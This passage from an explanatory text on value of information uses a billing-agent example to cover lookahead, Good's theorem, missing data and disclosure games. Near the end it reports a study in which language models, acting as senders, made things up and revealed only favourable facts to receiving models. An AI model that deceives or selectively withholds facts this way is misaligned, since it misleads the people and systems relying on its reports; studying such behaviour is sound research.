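*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* illustrates the second step with a model of air pollution and health. Each dot on a graph is one simulated run, plotted by the share of pollution due to transport and the number of strokes averted. A nested simulation would need a separate batch of runs for every share. The regression fits one curve to all the dots, so each run contributes to the estimates for nearby shares as well as its own.

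Strong and colleagues compared the methods on a model of two drug treatments with 19 uncertain inputs. They wanted the value of knowing how many patients respond to each drug, which was £248, and allowed each method 10,000 runs of the model:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nested, 1,000 outer and 10 inner draws | £352 | £25 |
| Nested, 100 outer and 100 inner draws | £223 | £49 |
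| Nested, 10 outer and 1,000 inner draws | £233 | £140 |
| Regression | £235 | £16 |

The nested estimate is far too high with few inner draws and varies too much between attempts with few outer draws. Nested simulation needed about 10 million runs to match the accuracy of the regression, which took less than a second.

A billing agent needs only one curve, the payoff from paying, because holding an invoice is always worth 0. It could simulate invoices, fit that payoff as a function of, for example, the invoice amount, and see where the curve falls below zero. If the curve never falls below zero, knowing the amount is worth nothing.

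The regression becomes difficult when the agent must estimate the joint value of many interacting facts. With five adjustable pieces per fact, a curve for six facts needs 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, coefficients, which is too many to estimate from 10,000 runs. Errors in the curve can also distort the estimated value. Straub and colleagues therefore prefer to use the curves only to choose an action at each point, and then score that action with the simulated utilities.

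Strong, Oakley and colleagues explain in *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information* that the same approach works for imperfect observations. The analyst simulates the data a study might produce along with each set of unknowns, then fits the curve to a summary of those data. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) extends this to studies that will have missing data.

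For problems that don't suit a regression, there are better versions of the nested method. Giles and Goda (2017), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, combine simulations with different numbers of inner draws, so that those with more draws only have to correct those with fewer. Under certain assumptions, halving the error then takes about four times as much computation, which is the usual rate for a simulation without an inner loop. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) builds on the same idea to remove the upward error.

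### Looking one step ahead

All these calculations use *one-step lookahead*, also called myopic analysis, which values an observation as if the agent had to act immediately after it. But an agent can often make a second observation after seeing the first, so valuing the first one exactly requires considering every sequence of observations that might follow. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, note that decision analysts and designers of expert systems have used one-step lookahead because the exact calculation is intractable.

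One-step lookahead fails when it takes several observations to change the choice, as with the two warning signs that are each worthless alone. Suppose the agent has two versions of the weak check whose errors are independent. A flag from one leaves the chance of invalidity at 7.8%, but flags from both raise it to 11.9%, which is enough to hold the payment. Together the checks are worth about 0.21. If each costs 0.1, the agent could run the first and use the second only after a flag, for an average cost of about 0.13 and a net gain of 0.08. An agent that looked only one step ahead would value the first check at zero and would not run it.

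One-step lookahead also fails when the first observation only makes another one possible. To run the ledger check, the agent may first have to find the purchase order number, which reveals nothing about whether the invoice is valid. One-step lookahead assigns no value to finding the number, although doing so makes possible a check worth 3.525. Tuisov describes the same problem in search algorithms, where exploring one position may be useful only because of the positions it leads to.

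These failures make it hard to guarantee how well an agent will do if it keeps choosing the best single observation. Some measures of information are submodular, meaning that each new observation adds less than it would have added earlier. For these measures, choosing one observation at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the value of information is not submodular, even in very simple models, because an agent may need several observations before it changes its action.

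One-step lookahead can only underestimate an observation's value, because the agent can always stop after that observation. If the one-step value is higher than the cost, the agent does better by looking than by acting at once. If it is lower, the agent should calculate the value of a few promising pairs or sequences of observations before deciding not to look. No sequence can be worth more than perfect information, so in the invoice example the agent should never plan to spend more than 5.

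Heckerman and colleagues suggest a way to look further ahead when there are many small pieces of evidence. They use the statistical properties of large samples to approximate the combined effect of a group of observations, without going through every combination of results.

### Facts the agent cannot obtain

Sometimes the agent has no way to learn a fact before it has to act. The first step is to leave such facts out when calculating the most it should spend on gathering information. In the example from Straub and colleagues, perfect information about everything would be worth €2.3 million. Much of that value comes from knowing the highest load that will ever hit the system, which no study can reveal. Perfect information about only the facts a study could reveal is worth €0.92 million, so that is the relevant limit for a research budget.

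When an agent cannot obtain a fact, the value of perfect information measures the average shortfall from the action that would have been best in hindsight, which *Identifying key parameters in cost-effectiveness analysis using value of information* calls *expected opportunity loss*. Paying falls short by 100 on the 5% of invoices that are invalid, an average of 5 across all invoices. Holding falls short by 10 on the 95% that are valid, an average of 9.5. The value of perfect information is the smaller average, 5. When no further research is worth its cost, the paper recommends deciding on current evidence despite the uncertainty, so an agent that could only pay or hold should pay.

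A large expected loss is also a reason to look for other actions. Suppose the bank offers a payment that the firm can recall within a month. After fees, it is worth 8 if the invoice is valid. If the invoice is invalid, the firm gets its money back but loses 10 in costs. This payment is worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 10 = 7.1, compared with 4.5 for an ordinary payment, so the agent gains 2.6 without learning whether the invoice is valid.

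The reversible payment also reduces the value of looking. A fully informed agent would still make an ordinary payment if the invoice was valid and hold it otherwise, for an expected utility of 9.5. The value of perfect information therefore falls from 5 to 9.5 − 7.1 = 2.4. The agent can now compare its options:

| Option | Expected utility | Better than a reversible payment if it costs less than |
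|---|---|---|
| Hold for good | 0 | – |
| Pay now | 4.5 | – |
| Make a reversible payment | 7.1 | – |
| Run the ledger check, then choose | 8.025 before costs | 0.925 |
| Wait until the truth is known | 9.5 before costs | 2.4 |
| Hand over to someone who knows the truth | 9.5 before costs | 2.4 |

When the agent could only pay or hold, the ledger check was worth 3.525, so a cost of 3 was acceptable. When the agent can also make a reversible payment, the check is worth only 0.925, so the agent should skip it at that cost.

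However, a new action can make other facts more valuable because it adds a threshold. The agent should now make an ordinary payment if the chance of invalidity is below 2.2%, hold if it is above 44.4%, and make a reversible payment in between. Suppose half of valid invoices and a tenth of invalid ones come with a confirmation from the buyer's own department. The chance of invalidity is 1.0% with a confirmation and 8.7% without one. Both are below the old threshold of 9.1%, so the confirmation used to be worth nothing. It is now worth 0.5, because the agent can make an ordinary payment when it sees one. An agent that finds a new option should screen the facts again.

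Waiting makes sense only if the fact is likely enough to turn up. If a supplier's statement would show whether the invoice is valid but has only a 50% chance of arriving in time, waiting is worth half of 2.4, or 1.2, less the cost of the delay. This assumes the statement is equally likely to arrive whether or not the invoice is valid.

The value of handing the decision to a person depends on what that person can see. A warehouse manager who knows whether the goods arrived can settle the question, so asking is worthwhile if it costs less than 2.4. Asking a reviewer who has only the same ledger as the agent, and makes the same mistakes, is worth no more than the ledger check.

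## Cases in which more information does not help

In the invoice examples so far, looking has never been worth less than zero before costs, because the agent could always ignore the result. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's version of this argument, that "the person is free to ignore the observation."

An agent can't always ignore what it has learned, and looking something up sometimes changes the situation. In these cases, free information can have negative value, and the usual formula overstates the value of a look-up.

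### Good's theorem

In 1967, I. J. Good published a theorem that addressed the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should make new observations. Under certain premises, deciding after a free observation has at least as high an expected utility as deciding now. The two are equal only if one action is best whatever the result.

The proof takes a few lines. For an action a and a result x, let f(a, x) be the part of the action's expected utility that comes from cases with that result:

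$$f(a,x)=\sum_s P(s)\,P(x\mid s)\,u(a,s)$$

An agent that decides now has to choose one action for all results. Call the best one a*. An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each result, and the best action for a given result is at least as good there as a*. Adding up over the results gives:

$$\sum_x\max_a f(a,x)\;\ge\;\sum_x f(a^*,x)\;=\;\max_a\sum_x f(a,x)$$

The ledger check, which flags 80% of invalid invoices and 5% of valid ones, shows this in numbers:

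| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −3.525 | 8.025 | 4.5 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action for each result | 0 | 8.025 | 8.025 |

The theorem is about averages. The firm still loses 10 each time the agent holds a valid invoice because of a false flag.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out how much the proof takes for granted. Its premises are:

- The agent gives each state a single probability and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
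- It learns exactly which one of a set of non-overlapping results is true.
- It updates by conditioning, which means that its new belief in each state is P(s | x), and it is certain that it will do this.
- It will then take whichever action is best by its new beliefs.
- Observing changes the agent's beliefs but not the states, the available actions or the payoffs.

### When looking changes the situation

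Skyrms illustrates the last premise with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When it's time to light the match, Costello is sure it's dry because he lit it earlier to check, but that test used it up.

The usual defence of the theorem is that such observations have a hidden drawback, so they were never free. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, apply this defence to a reader who hears the end of a detective novel before deciding whether to read it. Knowing the murderer makes the book less enjoyable, so the payoffs have changed. The defence works for cases like these. For example, if asking a supplier for documents would make the firm miss a discount of 2, the agent should subtract 2 from the value of asking.

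The harm is harder to see when it comes from other people's reactions. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne, which we can think of as a deal between a supplier and a buyer. The supplier can play safe and get 1, or cooperate and get 2 if the buyer cooperates too and 0 otherwise. If the supplier cooperates, the buyer gets 2 by cooperating too. The buyer also has two selfish options. One gives the buyer 3 and the other gives 0, but which is which depends on a fact that neither side knows. Choosing between them blindly gives the buyer only 1.5 on average, so the buyer cooperates and both get 2.

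Now suppose the buyer learns the fact and the supplier knows this. The supplier expects the buyer to take the payoff of 3, so it chooses the safe option. The buyer then gets at most 1.5, which is at least 0.5 less than it would have got without learning the fact. If the buyer had learned the fact in secret, its payoff would have risen by 1.

A billing agent faces a similar problem if suppliers find out what it checks. A dishonest supplier could copy details from real orders so that false invoices match the ledger. At a cost of 3, the ledger check stops being worthwhile if the share of invalid invoices it catches falls from 80% to below 69.5%. The agent should use the detection rate it expects after suppliers have adapted. Suppliers may also respond by sending fewer false invoices, a benefit the usual formula leaves out.

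### When an observation widens the range

Wheeler argues that information can hurt a person deciding alone, whereas many theorists accept this only for games. This is because some agents may have only a range of probabilities instead of a single one, for example because their records are incomplete, and an observation can make the range wider. Statisticians call this *dilation*.

Bradley and Steele give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. There are ten black and ten white marbles in total, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A marble is drawn from an urn chosen by a fair coin toss. The chance that it is black is exactly 50%, because any black marbles missing from one urn are in the other. A bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white therefore has an expected value of 1.

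If the agent learns which urn the coin picked, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. This is true for either urn, so the agent knows in advance that learning which one was picked will widen its range of estimates.

Whether this harms the agent depends on how it makes decisions with a range. One cautious rule, *gamma-maximin*, chooses the action with the best worst case. An agent that follows it would refuse the bet after learning the urn and get 0, but would accept the bet if it hadn't looked. It would therefore pay any amount below 1 to avoid free information.

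Under a more permissive rule, an agent rejects an action only if another is better under every probability in the range. After learning which urn it is, the agent is allowed either to bet or not, so it can't predict what it will do. If all the black marbles are in the first urn, looking is worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, compared with 1 for not looking. The value of looking depends on what the agent later does with each urn. Neither choice is clearly better, so the rule allows both. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never requires an agent to avoid free information, though it sometimes allows the agent to pay to avoid it. They argue that no plausible rule for ranges of probabilities does better.

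The same thing could happen with invoices. Suppose half arrive by email and half through a web portal, and 5% are invalid overall, but the firm doesn't know how the invalid ones divide between the two, so the rate for either channel could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Without knowing the channel, the agent should pay, for an expected utility of 4.5. Once it knows the channel, the expected utility of paying could be anywhere from −1 to 10. An agent that follows gamma-maximin would then hold every invoice and get 0, so seeing the channel lowers its expected utility by 4.5 per invoice. Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even if it is relevant to its prediction.

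The hidden-cost defence doesn't work here, because seeing the channel takes no time or money and doesn't change the actions or payoffs. A defender could define free information as information that the agent wouldn't pay to avoid, but Bradley and Steele point out that this would make the claim that nobody should pay to avoid free information empty.

Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, defends agents with ranges of probabilities in a different way. On this view, an agent values evidence if it defers to its better-informed self. Deference is simple to test when an agent uses single probabilities. For example, if the agent supposes that its informed self would give an event a probability of 70%, it should also give the event 70% on that supposition.

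Applying the same test to ranges gives an absurd result. The agent knows its informed range for a black marble will be 0 to 100%, so it would have to adopt that range now, even though it knows the chance is 50%. Molinari therefore proposes two other principles, Strong and Weak Total Trust, and shows that agents with ranges satisfy both. This is a good answer to the charge that such agents don't respect evidence. It is less useful to an agent deciding whether to look, because an agent can satisfy both principles and still be allowed to pay not to look.

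### Rules other than expected utility

An agent with exact probabilities can also have reason to avoid information if it doesn't maximise expected utility. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, use a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and the table shows the prizes in millions of dollars:

| Option | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
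| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but also prefer D to C. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because the two choices differ only in the last column, where both options in each pair pay the same.

Suppose someone with these preferences can first find out whether the number is above 11. If it is, their choice makes no difference. If it isn't, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D, so they would have to treat the two choices alike, and in at least one of them they would be willing to take the option they now reject. By their present preferences, they would do better not to look before making that choice. Some decision theorists think these preferences are reasonable, because D removes all risk and B doesn't. An AI agent could be in the same position if its designers gave it a rule with an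 extra penalty for risk.

Skyrms describes another exception, *evidential decision theory*, which rates an action by how good an outcome one would expect after learning that the agent had chosen it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either only a closed box or both that box and a visible $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Suppose the agent may look inside first, and the predictor is just as accurate about agents that look. An agent that looked would take both, whatever it saw, so looking would be a sign that the closed box was empty. An evidential agent would therefore refuse to look. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem does hold for *causal decision theory*, which counts only what an action brings about.

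### Agents that doubt their own reasoning

Agents that do maximise expected utility may still expect to reason badly about new information. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that the theorem requires an agent to be certain that it will update correctly. Few agents have good grounds for this certainty, since people make well-documented errors with probabilities, any physical system can malfunction, and language models often give probabilities that are inconsistent with one another.

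In Neth's main example, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on heads or tails for the second toss, or not bet. A bet wins her $1 if she is right and loses her $2 if she is wrong. She can also see the first toss before deciding. Seeing it shouldn't affect her choice, but she thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy. In that case, if the first toss is heads, she would become 90% sure that the second will be tails, and bet on tails. That bet is worth −$0.50 by her present beliefs, so seeing the first toss is worth −ε/2.

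Information can be useful and still have negative value overall. In a second example, the coin has an unknown bias, so after Ann sees one result, the probability that the next flip matches it is 2/3. If she updates correctly, she makes a modest bet worth about $0.33. If she overreacts and becomes 90% sure, she makes a much riskier bet worth −$2. If she overreacts with probability ε, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars on average, which is negative when ε is above 1/7.

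Neth generalises the value of information to cover such agents. The new formula replaces the best action after each result with the actions that the agent might actually take:

$$V(X)=\sum_x P(x)\sum_a P(\text{choose }a\mid x)\,EU(a\mid x)-\max_a EU(a)$$

EU(a | x) is the expected utility of action a after a correct update on x. The formula assumes that, for a given result, the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which action is really best. Under that assumption, Neth proves that doubts about updating correctly never raise the value of information. If the utilities can take any value in a range, there is always some decision for which an agent with such doubts should avoid free information.

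For the ledger check, let m be the share of flagged invoices that the agent would pay anyway, and h the share of unflagged invoices that it would hold for no good reason. The check is then worth:

$$3.525(1-m)-8.025h$$

If the check costs 3, it stops being worthwhile when m reaches about 15% or h reaches about 6.5%. Needless holding does more damage because the check leaves most invoices unflagged. An agent can estimate both shares from its past decisions.

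Hiding information can prevent some of these errors. Neth mentions blind grading, where teachers hide students' names from themselves because they might give too much weight to earlier work. A firm could likewise hide the day of arrival from a billing agent, since the agent should pay regardless of the day and knowing it could only cause mistakes.

Skyrms gives a more general condition for trusting one's future beliefs. If the agent knew only that it would later give an event a probability of 20%, it should give the event 20% now. If the agent expects all its future beliefs to meet this condition, the theorem holds even if it can't describe what it will observe. Ulysses's beliefs don't meet it, because he expects the sirens to convince him that the rocks are harmless and he knows now that they are dangerous. He is therefore right to avoid hearing the song or to make sure that he can't act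 on it. A billing agent can check its record to see whether about 20% of the invoices to which it gave a 20% chance of being invalid turned out to be invalid, as they should have.

### Misjudging what the evidence is

An agent may also be unable to tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. At a glance, an observer can place the hand only to within one step. If it points to 53, the observer learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the observer assigns a probability of 2/3 to an even number.

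Suppose the observer can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the number is even, or 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is odd. Before looking, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so the observer should buy neither. After looking, the observer would buy the bet on even and lose, because 53 is odd. The observer would buy the losing bet at every other position too, and can therefore foresee that looking is certain to lose 60 cents.

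The proof doesn't cover this case because the possible pieces of evidence overlap. "Between 52 and 54" and "between 51 and 53" can both be true. An observer who knew that the evidence was exactly "between 52 and 54" could work out that the hand was at 53, but a glance isn't precise enough for that.

Some philosophers object that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, so the theorem isn't obvious either. The example also works only if the glance leaves a probability above 25% on each neighbouring position. If the observer is 80% sure of the true position, looking is useful. Software can often avoid the problem, because a program can log the exact reading from a scanner or sensor. Different readings don't overlap, so the agent can condition on having received that reading, using the device's known error rates.

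### Planning before looking

In several of these cases, the agent would do well if it could make a plan before looking and be sure to follow it. The underlying principle, which Ahmed and Salow call *Conditionality*, is that an agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question if it can freely do so. The agent lists every plan that assigns an action to each answer, then chooses the one it presently prefers most. The list includes plans that assign the same action to every answer, so the best plan is at least as good as the best single action. This holds for agents with Allais's preferences too.

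The agent doesn't have to learn the answer itself, since a computer could carry out the plan. In the two-channel example, a billing agent could have a separate program pay every invoice, whether it came by email or through the portal. The agent would then keep the expected utility of 4.5.

Bradley and Steele warn against assuming that an agent will follow its plan. In their account, an agent can choose only among the acts open to it now, and has to predict its later choices as it would predict anyone else's. An agent that can't bind itself should therefore value the information by what it is likely to do with it, even if it has a better plan.

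Before relying on a computed value, an agent should ask:

1. Would looking change the payoffs, or how other people behave? If so, it should compare the whole situation after looking with the situation if it doesn't look. A private plan wouldn't solve this problem. In Osborne's game, the buyer would have to convince the supplier that it would cooperate whatever it learned.
2. Can it enforce a plan for each result? If it can, and it has a single probability for each state, the standard calculation is sound.
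3. If it can't, what would it probably do after each result? It should use those actions in Neth's formula, and consider hiding any facts that it tends to misuse.
4. Does it have only a range for some probability? It should then work out the range for each possible result. If the range would widen across a decision threshold, the agent should fix its action in advance or not look.

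## Reading the reason why information is missing

In the calculations so far, an agent that hasn't seen a fact keeps the belief it already had. This is right only if the fact is equally likely to be missing whatever its value. Otherwise, its absence is evidence about its value. For example, if dishonest suppliers ignore requests for a delivery note more often than honest ones do, a missing note makes dishonesty more likely.

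### Three ways for data to go missing

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can ignore the reason for a gap, and statisticians now sort gaps into three kinds. Fan (2026), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, defines them with two symbols. X is the complete data, made up of the values the analyst has seen, X<sub>obs</sub>, and the values that are missing, X<sub>mis</sub>. M records which values are missing. Consider a survey that asks people for their sex and their weight:

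- *Missing completely at random*: P(M | X) = P(M). The chance of a gap doesn't depend on any of the data. For example, the post office loses a bag of completed forms.
- *Missing at random*: P(M | X) = P(M | X<sub>obs</sub>). The chance of a gap depends only on what the analyst has seen. In Fan's example, men withhold their weight more often than women, but heavy and light men are equally likely to do so, as are heavy and light women.
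- *Missing not at random*: P(M | X) depends on X<sub>mis</sub>, even given X<sub>obs</sub>. For example, heavier people of either sex are more likely to skip the question.

When values are missing completely at random, the sample is smaller but not biased. Fan notes that values in real data are rarely missing this way.

If values are only missing at random, the analyst has to use the rest of the data to avoid bias. Suppose a survey has equal numbers of men and women, who weigh 85 kg and 70 kg on average. All the women give their weight, but only half the men do. The average answer is 75 kg, which is too low because most of the answers come from women. If the analyst averages each sex separately and then takes the mean of the two averages, the result is 77.5 kg, the true average. The analyst doesn't need to know why men are less willing to answer.

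This correction fails if heavier men are more likely to refuse, because the men who answered don't represent those who didn't. The analyst would then need to know how much heavier the men who didn't answer are, and the survey can't provide that.

### When the agent can ignore the reason

An agent can check whether a gap matters with Bayes' rule. Let s be a possible state of the world and x<sub>obs</sub> what the agent has seen. Then:

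$$P(s\mid x_{obs},\text{gap})\;\propto\;P(s\mid x_{obs})\;P(\text{gap}\mid s,x_{obs})$$

The symbol ∝ means the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. If the gap is equally likely in every state, given what the agent has seen, the last factor cancels and the belief stays the same, so the agent can ignore the reason for the gap. This is the idea behind Rubin's result that an analyst can't generally leave the cause of the gaps out of a likelihood calculation unless the data are missing at random.

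Whether the agent can ignore a gap therefore depends on what else it has seen. Suppose a fifth of deliveries go to an old depot, where a faulty scanner loses 70% of confirmations. The other depots lose 10%. Within each depot, confirmations are equally likely to be lost for valid and invalid invoices, but 8% of the old depot's invoices are invalid, compared with 4.25% elsewhere. If the agent knows which depot received the goods, it should use that depot's rate of invalid invoices and ignore the gap. If it doesn't, a missing confirmation makes the old depot more likely, which raises the chance that the invoice is invalid from 5% to 6.6%.

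Most methods for incomplete data assume that values are missing at random. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to identifiability problems with the alternative, meaning that different explanations can fit the same data equally well. An agent can't confirm the assumption from its own records, because the values it would need to check are the missing ones.

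### A missing delivery confirmation

Suppose a firm asks its suppliers to attach a signed delivery confirmation to each invoice. Its past audits show that the confirmation is missing from 60% of invalid invoices and 20% of valid ones. Some invalid invoices do have one, for example because they bill twice for a real delivery. For 1,000 invoices, the numbers would be:

| | Invalid | Valid | Total | Share invalid |
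|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation missing | 30 | 190 | 220 | 13.6% |
| Confirmation attached | 20 | 760 | 780 | 2.6% |
| All invoices | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

A missing confirmation raises the chance that an invoice is invalid from 5% to 13.6%, above the decision threshold of 9.1%. Paying such an invoice would lose 5 on average, so the agent should hold it. Since 22% of invoices lack a confirmation, checking for one saves an average of 0.22 × 5 = 1.1 per invoice.

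A missing confirmation works like a flag from the ledger check, so the same formula shows how strong the evidence has to be. If m₁ is the share of invalid invoices with the gap and m₀ the share of valid ones, the agent should hold invoices with the gap when:

$$5m_1>9.5m_0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{m_1}{m_0}>1.9$$

So the missing confirmation changes the choice only if confirmations are missing at least 1.9 times as often from invalid invoices as from valid ones. In this example they are missing three times as often.

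Only the ratio between the two rates matters when judging a single invoice. If a document were missing from 6% of invalid invoices and 2% of valid ones, its absence would also raise the chance of invalidity to 13.6%. But the document would be missing less often, so checking whether it is missing would be worth only 0.11 per invoice.

The break-even ratio depends on the other numbers in the decision. If 3% of invoices were invalid, it would be 3.2, and the agent should pay despite the missing confirmation. If the loss from an invalid invoice were 150 instead of 100, it would be 1.3. The reversible payment described earlier is best when the chance that the invoice is invalid is between 2.2% and 44.4%. If the firm could make that payment, the agent should use it with or without a confirmation, so knowing that the confirmation is missing would have no value for this decision.

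The ratio can also change over time. On the day an invoice arrives, the confirmation might be missing from 95% of invalid invoices and 90% of valid ones, because the paperwork is slow. That ratio is less than 1.1, so the agent should not yet treat a missing confirmation as evidence that the invoice is invalid. The figures of 60% and 20% might apply only after ten days.

An agent can easily count the missing confirmation twice if its 5% base rate already comes from invoices without confirmations. It can also easily lose this evidence if its software fills empty fields with a default or typical value, so it should record that a value was missing even if it fills in an estimate.

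### Silence as bad news

The cause of a gap matters most when somebody has chosen to create it. Two economists argued in 1981 that a buyer should assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may print it on the box or not, but may not lie. If every number is equally likely, the argument goes as follows:

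1. Suppose buyers treat an unlabelled box as average and pay for 50 apples. A seller with more than 50 apples would then do better to label the box.
2. The unlabelled boxes now hold 0 to 50 apples, or 25 on average, so buyers pay for only 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples would now do better to label theirs.
3. The average falls again, to 12.5, and more sellers add labels. This continues until only the empty boxes have no label.

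The same reasoning applies to vague labels. "At least six apples" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a proof that doesn't need the rounds. A seller can always reveal everything and get what the product is worth, so anything else it chooses to say must bring in at least that much. If buyers correctly interpret what sellers say, their expectations are right on average. Some sellers can then appear better than they are only if others appear worse, and any seller that would appear worse can reveal everything instead. So every seller ends up with the price that full disclosure would have brought. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

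If a supplier were in this position, an agent should treat a missing confirmation as proof that the invoice is invalid. However, the argument needs strong assumptions. The seller must be unable to lie, or a warranty must make lying pointless. Disclosing and checking the fact must take no money or effort. The seller must know the fact, and the buyer must know that the seller knows it. The buyer must also work out what silence means, which people often fail to do.

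Both papers relax some of these assumptions. Grossman shows that a warranty can take the place of disclosure when quality is too costly to describe or check but breakdowns are easy to see, because buyers would infer that a seller who offers less than full cover is trying to mislead them. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts out of many. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. An agent that lets a supplier pick three references out of twenty should likewise assume that none of the other seventeen is better than the worst of the three.

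### When the sender may have nothing to disclose

Milgrom points out that the model assumes buyers can tell when a seller is concealing something. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers nevertheless withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

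Suppose only three-quarters of the apple sellers have counted their apples, and the others can't prove that they haven't. Buyers would then pay for about 33 apples in an unlabelled box, and sellers who had counted 33 or fewer would leave their boxes unlabelled. About half the unlabelled boxes would come from sellers who never counted, with an average of 50 apples, and half from sellers hiding a low number, with an average of about 16.5. The overall average is about 33, which matches what buyers pay for, so no seller would gain by choosing differently.

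More generally, let q be the share of sellers who know their quality, and suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The price of a silent seller's product is then:

$$t=100\times\frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}$$

When q is 1, the price is zero, as Grossman and Milgrom found, but it rises quickly as q falls. The price is about 9 if just 1% of sellers are uninformed, and about 41 if half are. Silence still lowers the price, since an average product is worth 50, but a buyer who assumed the worst would be badly wrong about many silent sellers.

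Innocent gaps weaken the evidence against a supplier in the same way. Suppose a fault in the courier's system destroys half of all confirmations. Confirmations would then be missing from 80% of invalid invoices and 60% of valid ones, a ratio of only 1.33. An invoice without a confirmation would have a 6.6% chance of being invalid, so the agent should pay. Even a fault that destroyed only a fifth of confirmations would bring the ratio below 1.9.

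It can therefore help to ask whether the missing document exists before asking what it contains. If the courier reports that it gave the supplier a signed confirmation, the supplier can no longer claim to have nothing to send, and its silence becomes much stronger evidence.

### Language models that choose what to reveal

Real suppliers fall between the two theories. An agent can check some of their claims at a cost, can't check others, and doesn't know which omissions are innocent. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk to study how language models behave in this situation.

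One model, the sender, sees 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It writes a message to another model, the receiver, which then estimates all the facts. Tools can check half of the facts, but each check counts against the receiver, which can make at most two to eight checks, depending on the version of the game. The sender does better when the receiver's estimates are accurate for some facts and too generous for others. Each fact the sender states counts against it, and it is penalized if a check exposes a lie. Five models played both roles against one another, with 90 games per pairing.

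The ratings below come from these head-to-head results, averaged over the two sizes of game, and higher is better. The last two columns show how much each model left out as a sender, weighted by importance:

| Model | Rating as sender | Rating as receiver | Left out, 12 facts | Left out, 24 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 1.08 | 8% | 50% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.74 | 9% | 54% |
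| GPT-5 mini | 0.98 | 1.45 | 17% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 1.66 | 52% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.07 | 52% | 60% |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models that are better senders tend to be worse receivers. Kimi and Gemini fit this pattern well, but five models is a small sample, and GPT-4.1 mini was the worst in both roles. In the smaller game, its estimates were about as accurate as those of the other models, but it spent two to four times as much on checks. Its low rating as a receiver is therefore largely due to poor judgment about which checks were worth their cost.

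Gemini omitted the most, and the researchers report that this hurt its results by making receivers more pessimistic and sceptical. But the receivers' pessimism was mild overall. The researchers scored how far below average each receiver estimated the omitted values to be, with zero meaning that it assumed the average for all of them. With 12 facts, the scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.10. With 24 facts, where senders left out at least half, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini scored between −0.02 and 0, so they treated omissions as if they carried almost no information.

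Reading silence somewhat mildly is reasonable, because senders pay for each claim and may keep quiet to save money. An agent should still expect a sender to leave out the unfavourable facts first. In another version of the game, the receiver automatically learned the truth about any fact the sender mentioned. The sender (Grok) then largely stopped making things up, but it revealed only favourable facts, whereas the theory of full disclosure predicts that it would reveal everything. Claims were free only in a version without any checks, so saving money may also explain part of this silence.

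Pessimism about missing information can also favour the sender. In the paper's opening illustration, a hospital's agent leaves a patient's risk factors out of an insurance claim. The insurer's agent is suspicious and assumes the risk factors are bad. But it associates bad risk factors with severe complaints, so it assesses the claim too favourably. "Assume the worst" should mean assuming whatever the sender would least like the receiver to believe, which in this case is that the patient's complaints are mild.

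The models in these games date from 2025, and newer ones may draw better conclusions from silence.

### How people deal with what they cannot see

Experiments on people suggest that the main difficulty is noticing that information is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 Americans to recommend whether a school whose water supply was drying up should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side.

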